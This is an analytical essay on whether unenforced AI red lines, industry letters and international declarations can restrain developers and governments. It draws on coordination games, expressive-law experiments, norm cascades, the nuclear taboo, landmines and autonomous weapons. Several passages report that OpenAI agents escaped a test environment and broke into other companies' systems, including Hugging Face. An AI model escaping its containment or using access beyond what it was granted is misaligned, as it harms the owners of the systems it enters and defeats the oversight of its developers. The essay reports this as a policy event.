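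Later versions restored some of the language about pausing, but not the commitment to pause. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.1, from April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect by July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. That version also guarantees access to the completely unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance.

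### Staff ask for a way to slow down

By the summer of 2026, developers were saying openly that they couldn't restrain themselves alone. On 4 June Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or slow frontier model development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 28 July employees of several competing companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

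The letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once, with a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the letter's wording.

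Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the letter as a sign that the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. But the letter fits a stag hunt just as well, since players in either game would sign a request for help in achieving mutual restraint. A signature doesn't show whether a company would hold back once it was sure its rivals had, so we can't tell from the letter whether the companies need penalties or only reliable information about one another.

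Altman also said that OpenAI had paused its own training after its agents escaped a test environment that month and broke into other companies' systems. This is some evidence that self-interest restrains developers, since no regulator ordered the pause. But the pause came after the harm, and OpenAI had released a new flagship model by early September. In the same month, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

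Nolan reported that one of the models involved in the break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release. Companies have commercial reasons to delay a release, since a dangerous product can ruin its maker. They have less reason to stop training, because an unreleased model can still help them stay ahead. Self-interest may therefore lead companies to protect customers from a bad product sooner than they protect the world from a system that escapes during development.

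### Harms that pay

All of these arguments concern disasters that would also hurt the developer, but many red lines forbid harms that fall on other people. When a company sells a government the means to watch its whole population, the company gets paid, the government gets the control it wanted, and the people being watched bear the harm. That harm is also close to certain, so a small chance of ruin can't deter the company. The company would want to cross the line even without competitors, and if it has them, it can also argue that somebody else would take the contract. UNESCO's prohibitions on mass surveillance and social scoring are therefore neither redundant nor self-enforcing for the parties most likely to break them.

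Companies sometimes turn down such gains out of conviction or because their staff would object. Mowshowitz, who no longer puts much weight on Anthropic's promises, praised its stand in a dispute with the US Department of War. He has more hope for a company that refuses something now than for one that promises to refuse it later.

Self-interest gives developers only some of the reason they need to prevent misuse by customers. A developer whose model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon would face lawsuits and disgrace, but most of the harm would fall on others, and Shavell's limit on what the developer could pay would apply. The agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear launch decisions is a better candidate for a self-enforcing line, because a mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation on the country that made it. The government that would have to enforce a line against mass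 surveillance is often the customer.

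## The case that a rule can work by being stated

If developers are willing to hold back as long as their rivals do, they still need to know where to stop and whether the others will stop there too. They can learn both from a public rule, even if nobody enforces it. Legal scholars call this an expressive effect of law, a change in behaviour that comes from stating a law rather than from penalising those who break it. Laboratory games, Swiss elections and opinion surveys provide some evidence for it. According to the best-developed theory, the effect occurs mainly where everyone wants to avoid the same bad outcome, which is the case for some AI red lines but not others.

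### Meaning and effect

A government that bans social scoring declares that it won't rank its citizens by worth. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes argued in 2000 that such statements matter morally in themselves, because a state ought to act in ways that express the right attitudes towards people. Matthew Adler, in a sceptical overview of theories of this kind, had found no persuasive reason to value a law's meaning for its own sake. He pointed out that someone who judges laws by whether people get what they want may care what a government says, but normally only because of the effects of saying it. Anderson and Pildes replied that actions express attitudes in ways that the meaning of words doesn't capture.

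If they are right, a ban on social scoring could be worth declaring even if every government ignored it, though it wouldn't restrain them. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, was more interested in results. He studied how lawmakers could use legal statements to change social norms, and thought they should not enact a statement with bad consequences, however noble it seemed. By that standard, if Manheim is right that ignored red lines weaken later ones, good intentions don't justify drawing red lines that will be ignored.

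In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) defends only the causal claim that law influences behaviour independently of its sanctions. He argues that economists had ignored this influence, not that it is stronger than that of penalties. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, his later book attributes the influence to law's ability to help people coordinate and to signal new information and beliefs.

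### How an announcement selects an outcome

The idea of coordination without enforcement comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged nothing. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, which people choose because they expect others to expect them. McAdams argues that a public rule can create a focal point where none exists.

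Suppose two nuclear powers accept that humans must control launch decisions, but disagree about what this covers. State A wants a wide definition that also rules out using AI to filter radar warnings, while State B wants a narrow one that covers only the order to launch. Both would rather share a definition than treat each other's normal conduct as a breach. The payoffs below, with A's first, are ones McAdams uses for two people who want to meet but prefer different places.

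| | B adopts the wide definition | B adopts the narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the wide definition | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts the narrow definition | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If nothing makes either definition stand out, each state has to guess. In the equilibrium with guessing, each adopts its preferred definition two times in three. They then match only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. Talking may not help, because each will insist on its own definition.

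Now suppose the UN Secretary-General publicly recommends the narrow definition. He can't punish anyone, but if each state expects the other to follow him, B gets 2 and A gets 1. A dislikes the choice, but 1 is better than the 2/3 it could expect from guessing and the 0 it would get by holding out alone.

A recommendation of this kind partly avoids Aumann's objection to promises. A rival that promises restraint may only want to be believed, but an outsider who recommends a definition has no move of its own to hide. The outsider also needs little authority. In Schelling's example, a bystander directs traffic after the lights fail, and drivers obey because each expects the others to obey and nobody wants a crash.

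McAdams thinks law usually coordinates people better than a bystander can, because more people hear of it and it stands out from other messages. If many people have already recommended each of three measuring systems, one more recommendation changes nothing unless its source is special. This should worry anyone drafting another AI declaration, since governments, scientists and companies have already issued many.

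He also concedes that an announcement may fail when those who trust it have a lot to lose. Pilots might stop flying rather than rely on a voluntary system for avoiding collisions, even one their government recommended. The stag hunt has the same difficulty. If a state needs to be more than 7/8 sure that its rival will cooperate, a UN statement naming the better outcome may not make it that sure.

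A rule can also change behaviour by conveying information, even without a coordination problem. A smoking ban may convince people that smoke is more dangerous than they thought, or that more of their neighbours object to it. McAdams and Dhammika Dharmapala used the Condorcet jury theorem to explain how laws reveal risks. If 101 legislators each have an independent 60 per cent chance of judging a danger correctly, a majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, which gives people who know this a reason to take the vote seriously.

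A developer that underestimated the risk of its system might learn of the danger from a declaration and stop, even without fearing a penalty. But governments rarely judge independently, and they often sign because others have signed or because the text requires little of them. The 193 adoptions of the UNESCO recommendation are thus much weaker evidence than 193 separate judgements would be. The scientists' statement of 2024 was not binding either, but it may have been better evidence of danger because its signatories knew the subject.

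### In the laboratory

Eric Posner, in *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, complained that game-theoretic models of social norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". These models are better at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational choice than at showing that it must follow from it. An advocate of red lines could similarly attribute almost any restraint to a focal point, so the theory needs tests it could fail.

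Stating a rule works well when the players' interests match. McAdams reports an experiment in which two players had to choose the same one of three equally good outcomes. A suggestion from the experimenters raised their success rate from 40 to 98 per cent. In a harder version, the players could split the gains 7–3, 5–5 or 3–7. When the experimenters recommended the same unequal split in all six rounds, more than half of the players ignored them and stuck with 5–5. When the experimenters alternated which side got the 7, every player eventually followed the recommendation. A red line that permanently favoured the country with the best AI might meet similar resistance to the fixed unequal split.

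McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, used a game with sharper conflict, known as hawk-dove or chicken. Each player either insists on a prize or gives way. If only one insists, that player gets $2 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, each gets $1, and if both insist, each loses $1. Most of the 103 undergraduates in the experiment played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent.

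In some sessions the experimenter spun a pointer before each round, and it landed on an instruction for one player to insist and the other to give way. Everyone could see that the result was random, and the experimenter said they were free to ignore it. Yet 65 per cent of choices followed the pointer, compared with 51 per cent that would have matched by chance in sessions without a message. The figure was 74 per cent when a randomly chosen student wrote the instruction on a blackboard, and 76 per cent when the student had earned the role in a quiz. The difference between those two isn't significant, so earning the role added almost nothing. Players also thought it unfair when an opponent insisted against the instruction, although they had no moral reason to obey a pointer.

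McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, tested whether a legal rule would work like the pointer. They asked 361 people to imagine a dispute with a stranger over a cat that each had acquired in good faith. Some read that the law favoured the stranger but that neither the courts nor the police would enforce it. In a hawk-dove version, where the cat would disappear and might be destroyed if both people insisted on keeping it, knowing the law reduced the share who insisted from 44 to 27 per cent.

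In another version, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, insisting was the better choice whatever the stranger did. The law then made almost no difference, with 66 per cent insisting without it and 64 per cent with it. McAdams and Nadler had predicted this pattern, although the difference between the law's effects in the two games was not statistically significant. In both versions, people who said they had chosen what was deserved almost entirely ignored the law. Governments that are certain of their cause may be just as hard to influence.

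Some experiments found that a stated rule can also help when each person gains by free-riding and ignoring the rule costs little. In *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) put 108 students in groups of six and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token contributed earned the group 1.8 tokens, but only 0.3 went to the contributor. The required minimum contribution was 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session.

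The experimenters checked each student with a probability of one in twelve. They charged a checked student 1.2 tokens for every token given below the minimum and paid 1.2 for every token above it, an average incentive of 0.1 tokens per token after accounting for the chance of being checked. Even with this incentive, contributing a token returned only 0.4 tokens, so a selfish student should have given nothing, whatever the minimum. The stated minimum still clearly affected contributions. It influenced what students expected others to give. It also changed how much they were willing to give for any given amount that others gave, which suggests that it altered what they thought they ought to do.

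Galbiati and Vertova (2014), in *How laws affect behavior*, found that obligations had a sizeable effect on cooperation even without incentives, and that cooperation lasted longer when they added incentives too weak to sway a selfish player. *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games* reports that obligations alone influenced how fast contributions declined but couldn't sustain cooperation. A modest penalty might therefore do more for a red line than its size suggests, while a line with no penalty would be least reliable in a long competition.

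People also respond to how a rule came about. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, groups of three could vote for a fine too small to make contributing profitable. Contributions under the fine were three times as high when the group had voted for it as when the experimenters imposed it. A vote for the fine suggested that the voter intended to contribute, since the fine would leave a free-rider worse off. *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law* (Hermstrüwer and Khesali, 2025) likewise found that revealing the outcome of a vote significantly reduced stealing in a game without formal enforcement. A signature on an AI declaration is a weaker signal than a vote for a fine, because an insincere government loses almost nothing by signing.

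### Swiss voters and the one-dollar fine

Outside the laboratory, researchers struggle to separate the effect of stating a law from the effect of its penalties. Robert Cooter, a founder of the expressive theory, pointed to dog owners in Berkeley who cleaned up after their pets once a law required it, although officials hardly enforced the law. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, objected that such examples lack a comparison with places where the law didn't change, so the streets might have become cleaner anyway.

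Funk found a better test in Switzerland. In 1951, five cantons, or states, fined people who didn't vote, usually less than a dollar. Four of them later abolished the duty to vote, at different times. She compared turnout in national parliamentary elections across all cantons from 1951 to 1999, adjusting for factors such as age, education and national trends. Abolishing the duty reduced turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points on average.

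The loss of such a small fine could hardly explain this by itself. If such small incentives mattered that much, the convenience of postal voting should have raised turnout, but it had no significant effect. Funk concluded that abolition had mostly weakened the moral reason to vote.

But the effect varied widely between cantons. Turnout fell by between 5 and nearly 20 per cent in three of them but didn't change noticeably in Zurich, where it may already have been falling before the repeal. With only four repeals, one unusual canton can change the average a lot. The study also measured the effect of withdrawing an old rule, which may differ from the effect of announcing a new one. If the effect carries over to AI, a developer that deletes a red line might weaken restraint more than a developer that never drew one.

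An unenforced domestic law has a further advantage over an international declaration because it can benefit from the enforcement of other laws. McAdams notes that people pay attention to laws partly because most carry penalties, and people can't tell which ones officials ignore until they look. Still, Rasmusen (2015) writes in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and he questions whether they are even the typical motive.

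### From citizens to governments

Geisinger and Stein (2007), in *A Theory of Expressive International Law*, extend the theory to treaties. They argue that states want to belong to the global community and have its good opinion, just as people want the esteem of groups they belong to, so a state may follow a treaty to keep that esteem. They consider this especially important for human rights, where governments rarely coerce one another, but they acknowledge evidence that human rights regimes are ineffective. Their theory could fit that evidence if governments earn most of the esteem by joining a treaty and lose little by breaking it afterwards.

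Voters might make breaches politically harder. In an experiment in two national US surveys, Geoffrey Wallace found that learning that torture would breach international law reduced support for it, especially where the pressure to use torture was strongest. Sarah Kreps and Wallace later found that legal arguments also reduced support for drone strikes. But *International law, constitutional law, and public support for torture* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) found that legal prohibitions had no discernible effect on Americans' support for torture.

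Results elsewhere are mixed. Australians became more likely to oppose their country's policy on boat arrivals when they learned that it broke international law. In other studies, after hearing the legal argument, Israelis became more willing to condone torture and Turks less willing to accept more refugees. A possible explanation is Nadler's (2017) argument that the values of people's groups shape how they understand and respond to law, so a rule that looks like foreign pressure could provoke defiance.

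Two experiments by Adam Chilton bear more directly on AI declarations. *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found qualified support for the idea that democracies obey the laws of war when they expect their enemies to. This suggests that the public might support an AI red line more firmly if rivals had accepted it. In the other experiment, described in Opinio Juris' *Survey Says* (2014), mentioning treaty obligations did more to build support for reforming solitary confinement in American prisons than a general appeal to human rights did. But most AI declarations are soft law, so when a government ignores one, campaigners can't point to a broken treaty.

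All these surveys measure opinions about policies, and a government can ignore public opinion or keep the policy secret. The surveys may also affect the opinions they measure. *Breaking Bad?* found that asking Americans for their views on war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's legal obligations. Reporting earlier survey results could also increase support for such crimes. Publicizing how many people would tolerate crossing a red line might likewise make crossing it seem more acceptable.

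### Which AI lines pose a coordination problem

Announcing a red line is most likely to work when the parties accept a limit in principle but need to agree where it lies. For example, developers need the same test for self-replication if they want to compare results, and governments that share incident reports need a common idea of which incidents are serious. Each may prefer a different standard, but any shared standard could be better than none. In such cases, Segerie's argument that an arbitrary threshold can work holds even without a regulator, if a prominent body chooses the threshold. The argument fails once a company can gain more by moving the threshold than by using the same one as everyone else.

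A repeated prisoner's dilemma can also contain a problem of this kind. McAdams and Nadler give the example of people who fish in the same bay and could prevent overfishing by limiting licences, catches or fishing days. They can punish cheats by fishing more, but only if they agree on what cheating is. Rival AI companies might likewise resume a dangerous kind of training if one of them broke a shared rule. A declaration could define a breach, but it wouldn't show the companies what their rivals are doing. It would also help less if the companies believed that one decisive lead would end the race, since nobody could retaliate afterwards.

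Human control of nuclear launch decisions probably has a coordination element too, and so does a limit on superintelligence among governments that fear losing control of it. An announced limit wouldn't stop a government that was confident it could safely build superintelligence first.

A ban on mass surveillance gives governments almost nothing to coordinate, but it might still affect the companies that supply them, much as McAdams says a no-smoking rule affects smokers. The rule can make non-smokers more willing to complain and lead smokers to expect complaints, so smokers stop even if no official enforces it. If an AI company's staff object to a surveillance contract, they and their managers may both want to avoid a public fight. A declared red line could then encourage the staff to insist and the managers to give way.

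A rule can work this way only where a fight would hurt both sides. McAdams notes that an exceptionally strong fighter may gain from a clash, so society needs sanctions to stop him. A government that can jail its critics is in much the same position, and so is a company that can easily replace staff who object.

Whether an unenforced rule works also depends on when it is stated. Once everyone drives on the right, an unenforced instruction to drive on the left will probably change nothing, because each driver expects the others to stay on the right. Companies and governments have already settled into some of the conduct that campaigners want to prohibit. A red line drawn before a practice spreads doesn't have to overcome such expectations.

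### Whether vague words can serve

McAdams and Nadler expect a law to create a focal point only if people know about it, most of them interpret it the same way, and nothing else makes a different outcome stand out. Many AI declarations fail at least one of these conditions. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own threshold, so companies have no common one to converge on. The phrase "meaningful human control" competes with the American wording about appropriate human judgement and with China's narrower description of the weapons at issue.

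A vague red line can still coordinate expectations about obvious cases. Governments may disagree about how closely a commander must supervise a weapon, but few would claim that a machine that chooses and attacks people with no human involvement is under meaningful human control. The line gives much less guidance about a weapon that a commander launches and could, in theory, recall. Governments are more likely to build that kind of weapon first, so they may face the unclear cases before the obvious ones.

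A body with no power to punish could reduce the vagueness by ruling on disputed cases. McAdams's best example is medieval Iceland, where for several centuries courts resolved disputes and set penalties without police or sheriffs to enforce them. A ruling made it easier for the winner to gather relatives who would enforce it, and easier for the loser's potential allies to stay away. Both sides therefore expected the winner to insist, so the loser had reason to give way. But this relied on relatives who were willing to fight. A ruling that a state or developer had crossed an AI red line would have similar force only if other governments were prepared to act on it, for example by withholding chips or market access.

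## The case that declarations build norms over time

A declaration that restrains nobody when governments sign it may still matter decades later if it helps change what people expect of a decent government or company. This argument doesn't assume that signatories are sincere, or that rivals would hold back if they could trust one another. It depends on norms, which are shared expectations about what actors of a given kind ought to do. People drive on the right to avoid a crash, but when they follow a norm such as queuing, they would usually also be ashamed to break it.

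### Three stages

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how norms spread among states. First, a few committed people try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, helped found the Red Cross after seeing the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, and he and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff weren't spoils of war. Such campaigners act mostly from empathy or belief. They need an organisation to work through, and they often have to invent language for the problem, as the people who talk about AI "red lines" have done.

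If a norm's advocates win over enough governments, the second stage begins, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm cascade, following Cass Sunstein. States now adopt the norm quickly because many others already have. Early adopters, international organisations and campaigners praise governments that join and criticise those that don't. Leaders give in because they want to belong and be well thought of, and because their citizens judge them partly by comparison with other countries. In the third stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit and hardly discuss it. Professional training helps by teaching doctors or soldiers how people in their profession behave. An AI norm would have reached this stage if engineers regarded a system that could launch missiles by itself as simply bad engineering.

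Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. Twenty countries adopted it between the 1848 meeting of American campaigners at Seneca Falls and 1930. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but afterwards some did so with no domestic pressure. Some of the later adopters were new countries writing their first constitutions, so the jump exaggerates how many governments changed their minds.

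Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that when states justify breaking a norm, they show that they recognise it. In the 1990s the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if it hadn't recognised a norm against them. The same test applies to cheap talk, because nobody needs to justify breaking a promise that no one took seriously. By that standard, Anthropic's long defence of dropping its commitment to pause is evidence that a norm had formed among its staff and critics, although the norm was too weak to make the company keep its promise.

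The theory draws mostly on campaigns that succeeded. Many campaigners for women's votes also campaigned against alcohol, but the norm against drinking never spread as widely. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms stall and that nobody has explained why tipping occurs. They cite a hypothesis from Margaret Keck and Sikkink that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the causal chain leading to the injury is short. If they are right, a ban on autonomous weapons would be more likely to spread than a limit on self-improving AI, where the harm is hypothetical and the causal chain is long.

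### How close AI is to tipping

Finnemore and Sikkink propose two rough conditions for a norm cascade. It rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, which today means about 65 of the UN's 193 members. Those adopters also need to include some of the critical states, without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. For landmines, the critical states included countries that made or used the mines.

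| Text of 2026 | States | Share of UN members | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, as of 10 November | 9 | 5 per cent | Neither |
| Call for Control, as of 21 September | 20 | 10 per cent | Neither |
| Delhi statement, February | 86 | 45 per cent | Both |

If the European Commission's signature on the list published by Finland's president counted for all 27 EU members, the Call for Control would have the support of 39 states, still only a fifth of the total. The Delhi statement meets both conditions, but it contains no rule that a government could break, so its 86 signatures aren't a step towards any particular norm. The number of signatures indicates progress towards a norm only when states have adopted a definite expectation, and the 2026 texts with more substance have far fewer signatories.

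The absence of critical states matters more for some red lines than for others. The norm against landmines spread even though the United States refused to sign the treaty, and each country that gave up its mines made some fields safer regardless. But if 190 countries observed a limit on superintelligence and one of the two leading AI powers didn't, the danger might be almost as great as before.

Companies may be critical actors too. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Paul Wapner's research on environmental campaigners who approached polluters directly, for example to get McDonald's to change its sandwich boxes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration although the US government did not, so a norm could in principle form among developers before the US government accepts one. But Google and Meta did not sign, and a norm among developers would do little to limit governments' own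 weapons or surveillance.

### Views that people had hidden

The economist Timur Kuran described how opinion can change much faster than persuasion would allow. People often hide what they think because they expect others to disapprove. Suppose ten researchers at a company all privately want to slow down. One will say so whatever happens, a second will speak if one person has, a third if two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. But if the second researcher needs two others to go first, only one ever speaks, even though all ten hold the same opinions as before. A public call from outside the company could then count as the second voice and lead the rest to speak.

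The letter in which staff of competing AI companies asked for a way to slow down looks like this kind of cascade. Most of the signatories joined within about a day, which is too quick for much persuasion. But OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems that same month, so some signatories may have changed their minds rather than revealed views they already held. Anonymous surveys from before the break-in would help distinguish between these explanations.

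In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein were mainly worried about the harm such cascades do. People also repeat alarming claims because everyone else seems to believe them, and keep quiet about their doubts. Kuran and Sunstein thought this had led American regulators to spend heavily on minor risks. For the same reason, a long list of signatories may overstate support for a red line. If many leaders signed to avoid standing out, they could abandon the line just as quickly once a few prominent signatories did.

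### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although for most of that time no treaty forbade the nuclear powers to do so. Deterrence explains why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other, but it explains less well why the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam rather than use nuclear weapons against opponents that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using them had developed, partly through the work of anti-nuclear campaigners and states without the bomb. In 1961, for instance, the UN General Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to the UN Charter, over American opposition.

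Tannenwald's evidence comes largely from what American officials told one another. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the taboo as an obstacle and wanted to get rid of it. By the Gulf War of 1991, leaders hardly treated nuclear use as a real option. This looks like movement from the second stage to the third. It could also reflect better conventional weapons, which left fewer jobs that only a nuclear bomb could do. Fear of Soviet retaliation may also have discouraged nuclear use in the earlier wars.

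Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the nuclear taboo in 2013 by asking Americans about an imaginary al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both attacks had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 45 per cent, about 51 per cent did. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino, about 56 per cent preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

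People who held a strict taboo would have refused that trade. The results suggest that most of the public judges nuclear weapons by what they achieve, though four in five still avoided them when they offered no advantage. Tannenwald's account of officials could still hold, since officials have more at stake than survey respondents and know that other governments will copy what they do. But the results make the taboo a less reassuring model for AI. Support for human control of nuclear launches might fall in the same way if voters or generals believed that an automated system was twice as likely to stop an attack.

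A new norm spreads more easily when campaigners can attach it to an old one, as they attached the ban on chemical weapons to an older revulsion against poison. Human control of nuclear launches has this advantage, and Biden and Xi had already accepted the principle. Yet in 2025, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against a UN resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. It shows that the agreement between the two presidents had not yet made nuclear powers feel obliged to endorse the principle. It doesn't prove that the four states want machines to make launch decisions, because the resolution also looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which they have other reasons to resist.

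### Landmines

The campaign against anti-personnel mines moved much faster than the one for women's votes. Six organisations founded it in 1992, and Canada later invited governments to Ottawa to sign a ban. By May 1997, 60 states supported the ban, about a third of the total. France and Britain, which both produced mines, backed it in the middle of the year, and Nelson Mandela's South Africa was particularly influential in Africa. More than 120 states signed in December. The treaty is legally binding and requires members to report on their stockpiles, but it sets no international penalty for a breach.

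Petrova argues that this cascade, and a similar one against cluster munitions in 2008, took off partly because the United States, Russia and China opposed both bans. On her account, campaigners and sympathetic governments turned that opposition into a reason for others to take a stand. The absence of the United States and China from the Call for Control may therefore be less of a handicap than it seems, at least for getting signatures.

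The landmine norm also influenced some governments that never joined the treaty. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and stopped exporting them in 1992, before there was a treaty. China also stopped exporting them. But in November 2024 President Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban. Russia laid them on a huge scale after invading Ukraine in 2022.

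Because of that war, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty, and by late February 2026 all five had left. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. All six border Russia, but so does Norway, which stayed in. Around 160 members remain, and the governments that left explained at length why they felt forced to, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test means they still recognised the norm. But they also left as a group, with Finland following its neighbours within weeks, much as states join during a cascade. The norm had spread without Russia, and members bordering Russia gave it up when they expected to fight an army that used mines freely.

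Theories of norm decay explain this better than the three-stage account does. Ryder McKeown argued in 2009 that the stages can run backwards. His example was torture, which American officials had treated as a closed subject until some began to defend harsh interrogation after the September 2001 attacks. Once people debate an internalised norm again, it has already lost some of its force. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, who studied norms that disappeared, argued in 2012 that a norm is in danger when some states break it and no others can or will punish them, because more states then break it too. Norms therefore still need enforcement, though the penalty can be informal.

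### Autonomous weapons

The norm against weapons that choose and attack people by themselves should be the AI norm most likely to cascade, because the harm is bodily and the chain from cause to injury is short. Governments have discussed such weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2023, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on them by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

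Support has barely moved since. The campaign's 2024 report gives 161 votes in favour, its 2025 report 156 and its 2026 report 163. Small changes mean little, because delegations miss votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that five more states recorded a yes when the full Assembly voted in 2024. Around 84 per cent of UN members have backed these resolutions from the start, far more than a third, and no cascade in conduct has followed. But the resolutions asked for little. The first stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons and requested a report, and the 2025 resolution urged the Geneva group to finish drafting elements of an agreement, so a state could support either and go on building the weapons.

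A better measure is the number of states ready to negotiate on the draft that the Geneva group has been revising since 2024. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports 42 in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later. Their share of UN members rose from 22 to at least 36 per cent, passing Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold. In the same month, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Readiness to negotiate isn't yet acceptance of a ban, but the trend is the closest parallel in AI to the months before the landmine treaty.

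The talks then stalled. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and Brazil and six other countries proposed starting them at a November conference in Geneva. But the talks need consensus, and states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents.

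Governments don't usually bargain through the night over words they consider empty. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes such bargaining. Russia blocked the formal opening over the EU's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week. The final wording avoids "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia presumably feared that the latter phrase would make later demands harder to refuse, which is roughly what defenders of declarations say such phrases do.

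The landmine campaigners faced the same obstacle in 1996, when this convention's members failed to agree on a ban, and they got their treaty by leaving. Rauf expects that states committed to binding rules may do the same if the talks of 2027 and 2028 achieve nothing. More than 70 states could sign their own treaty without anyone else's consent. It is less certain that the treaty would restrain Russia, Israel or the United States. Armies fought for decades without relying much on landmines, but drones caused most of this year's casualties in Ukraine, according to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Most of those drones have human operators, but jamming can cut the link between them, which gives armies a strong reason to let drones finish attacks alone.

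### Whether norms can form in time

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said after the Geneva meeting that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, and even the landmine campaign took five. Developers release more capable AI models every few months, so a norm that takes five years to spread could apply to systems that nobody builds any more.

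The objection is strongest against red lines that depend on capability, such as a test score for self-replication, since the score may be out of date before governments have agreed on it. It is weaker against red lines on use, because a rule like "a person must decide whether to launch" will mean the same thing in ten years, however good the software is. But armies could adopt the prohibited practice before the norm is established. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts but aren't yet widespread, which leaves some time.

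Defenders reply that a shock can shorten the process. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, states agreed treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond. AI's shock came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into several targets, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Many statements followed. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes three days in September. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control. On the Tuesday, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. The Paris declaration and the Bridgetown summit came in November.

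Some of this would have happened anyway, because leaders meet at the UN every September and often make announcements there. Still, no state was among the supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, and a year later the leaders of 20 countries signed a text that cited AI systems breaking into real-world systems. The break-in probably brought governments into the discussion sooner than campaigners alone could have.

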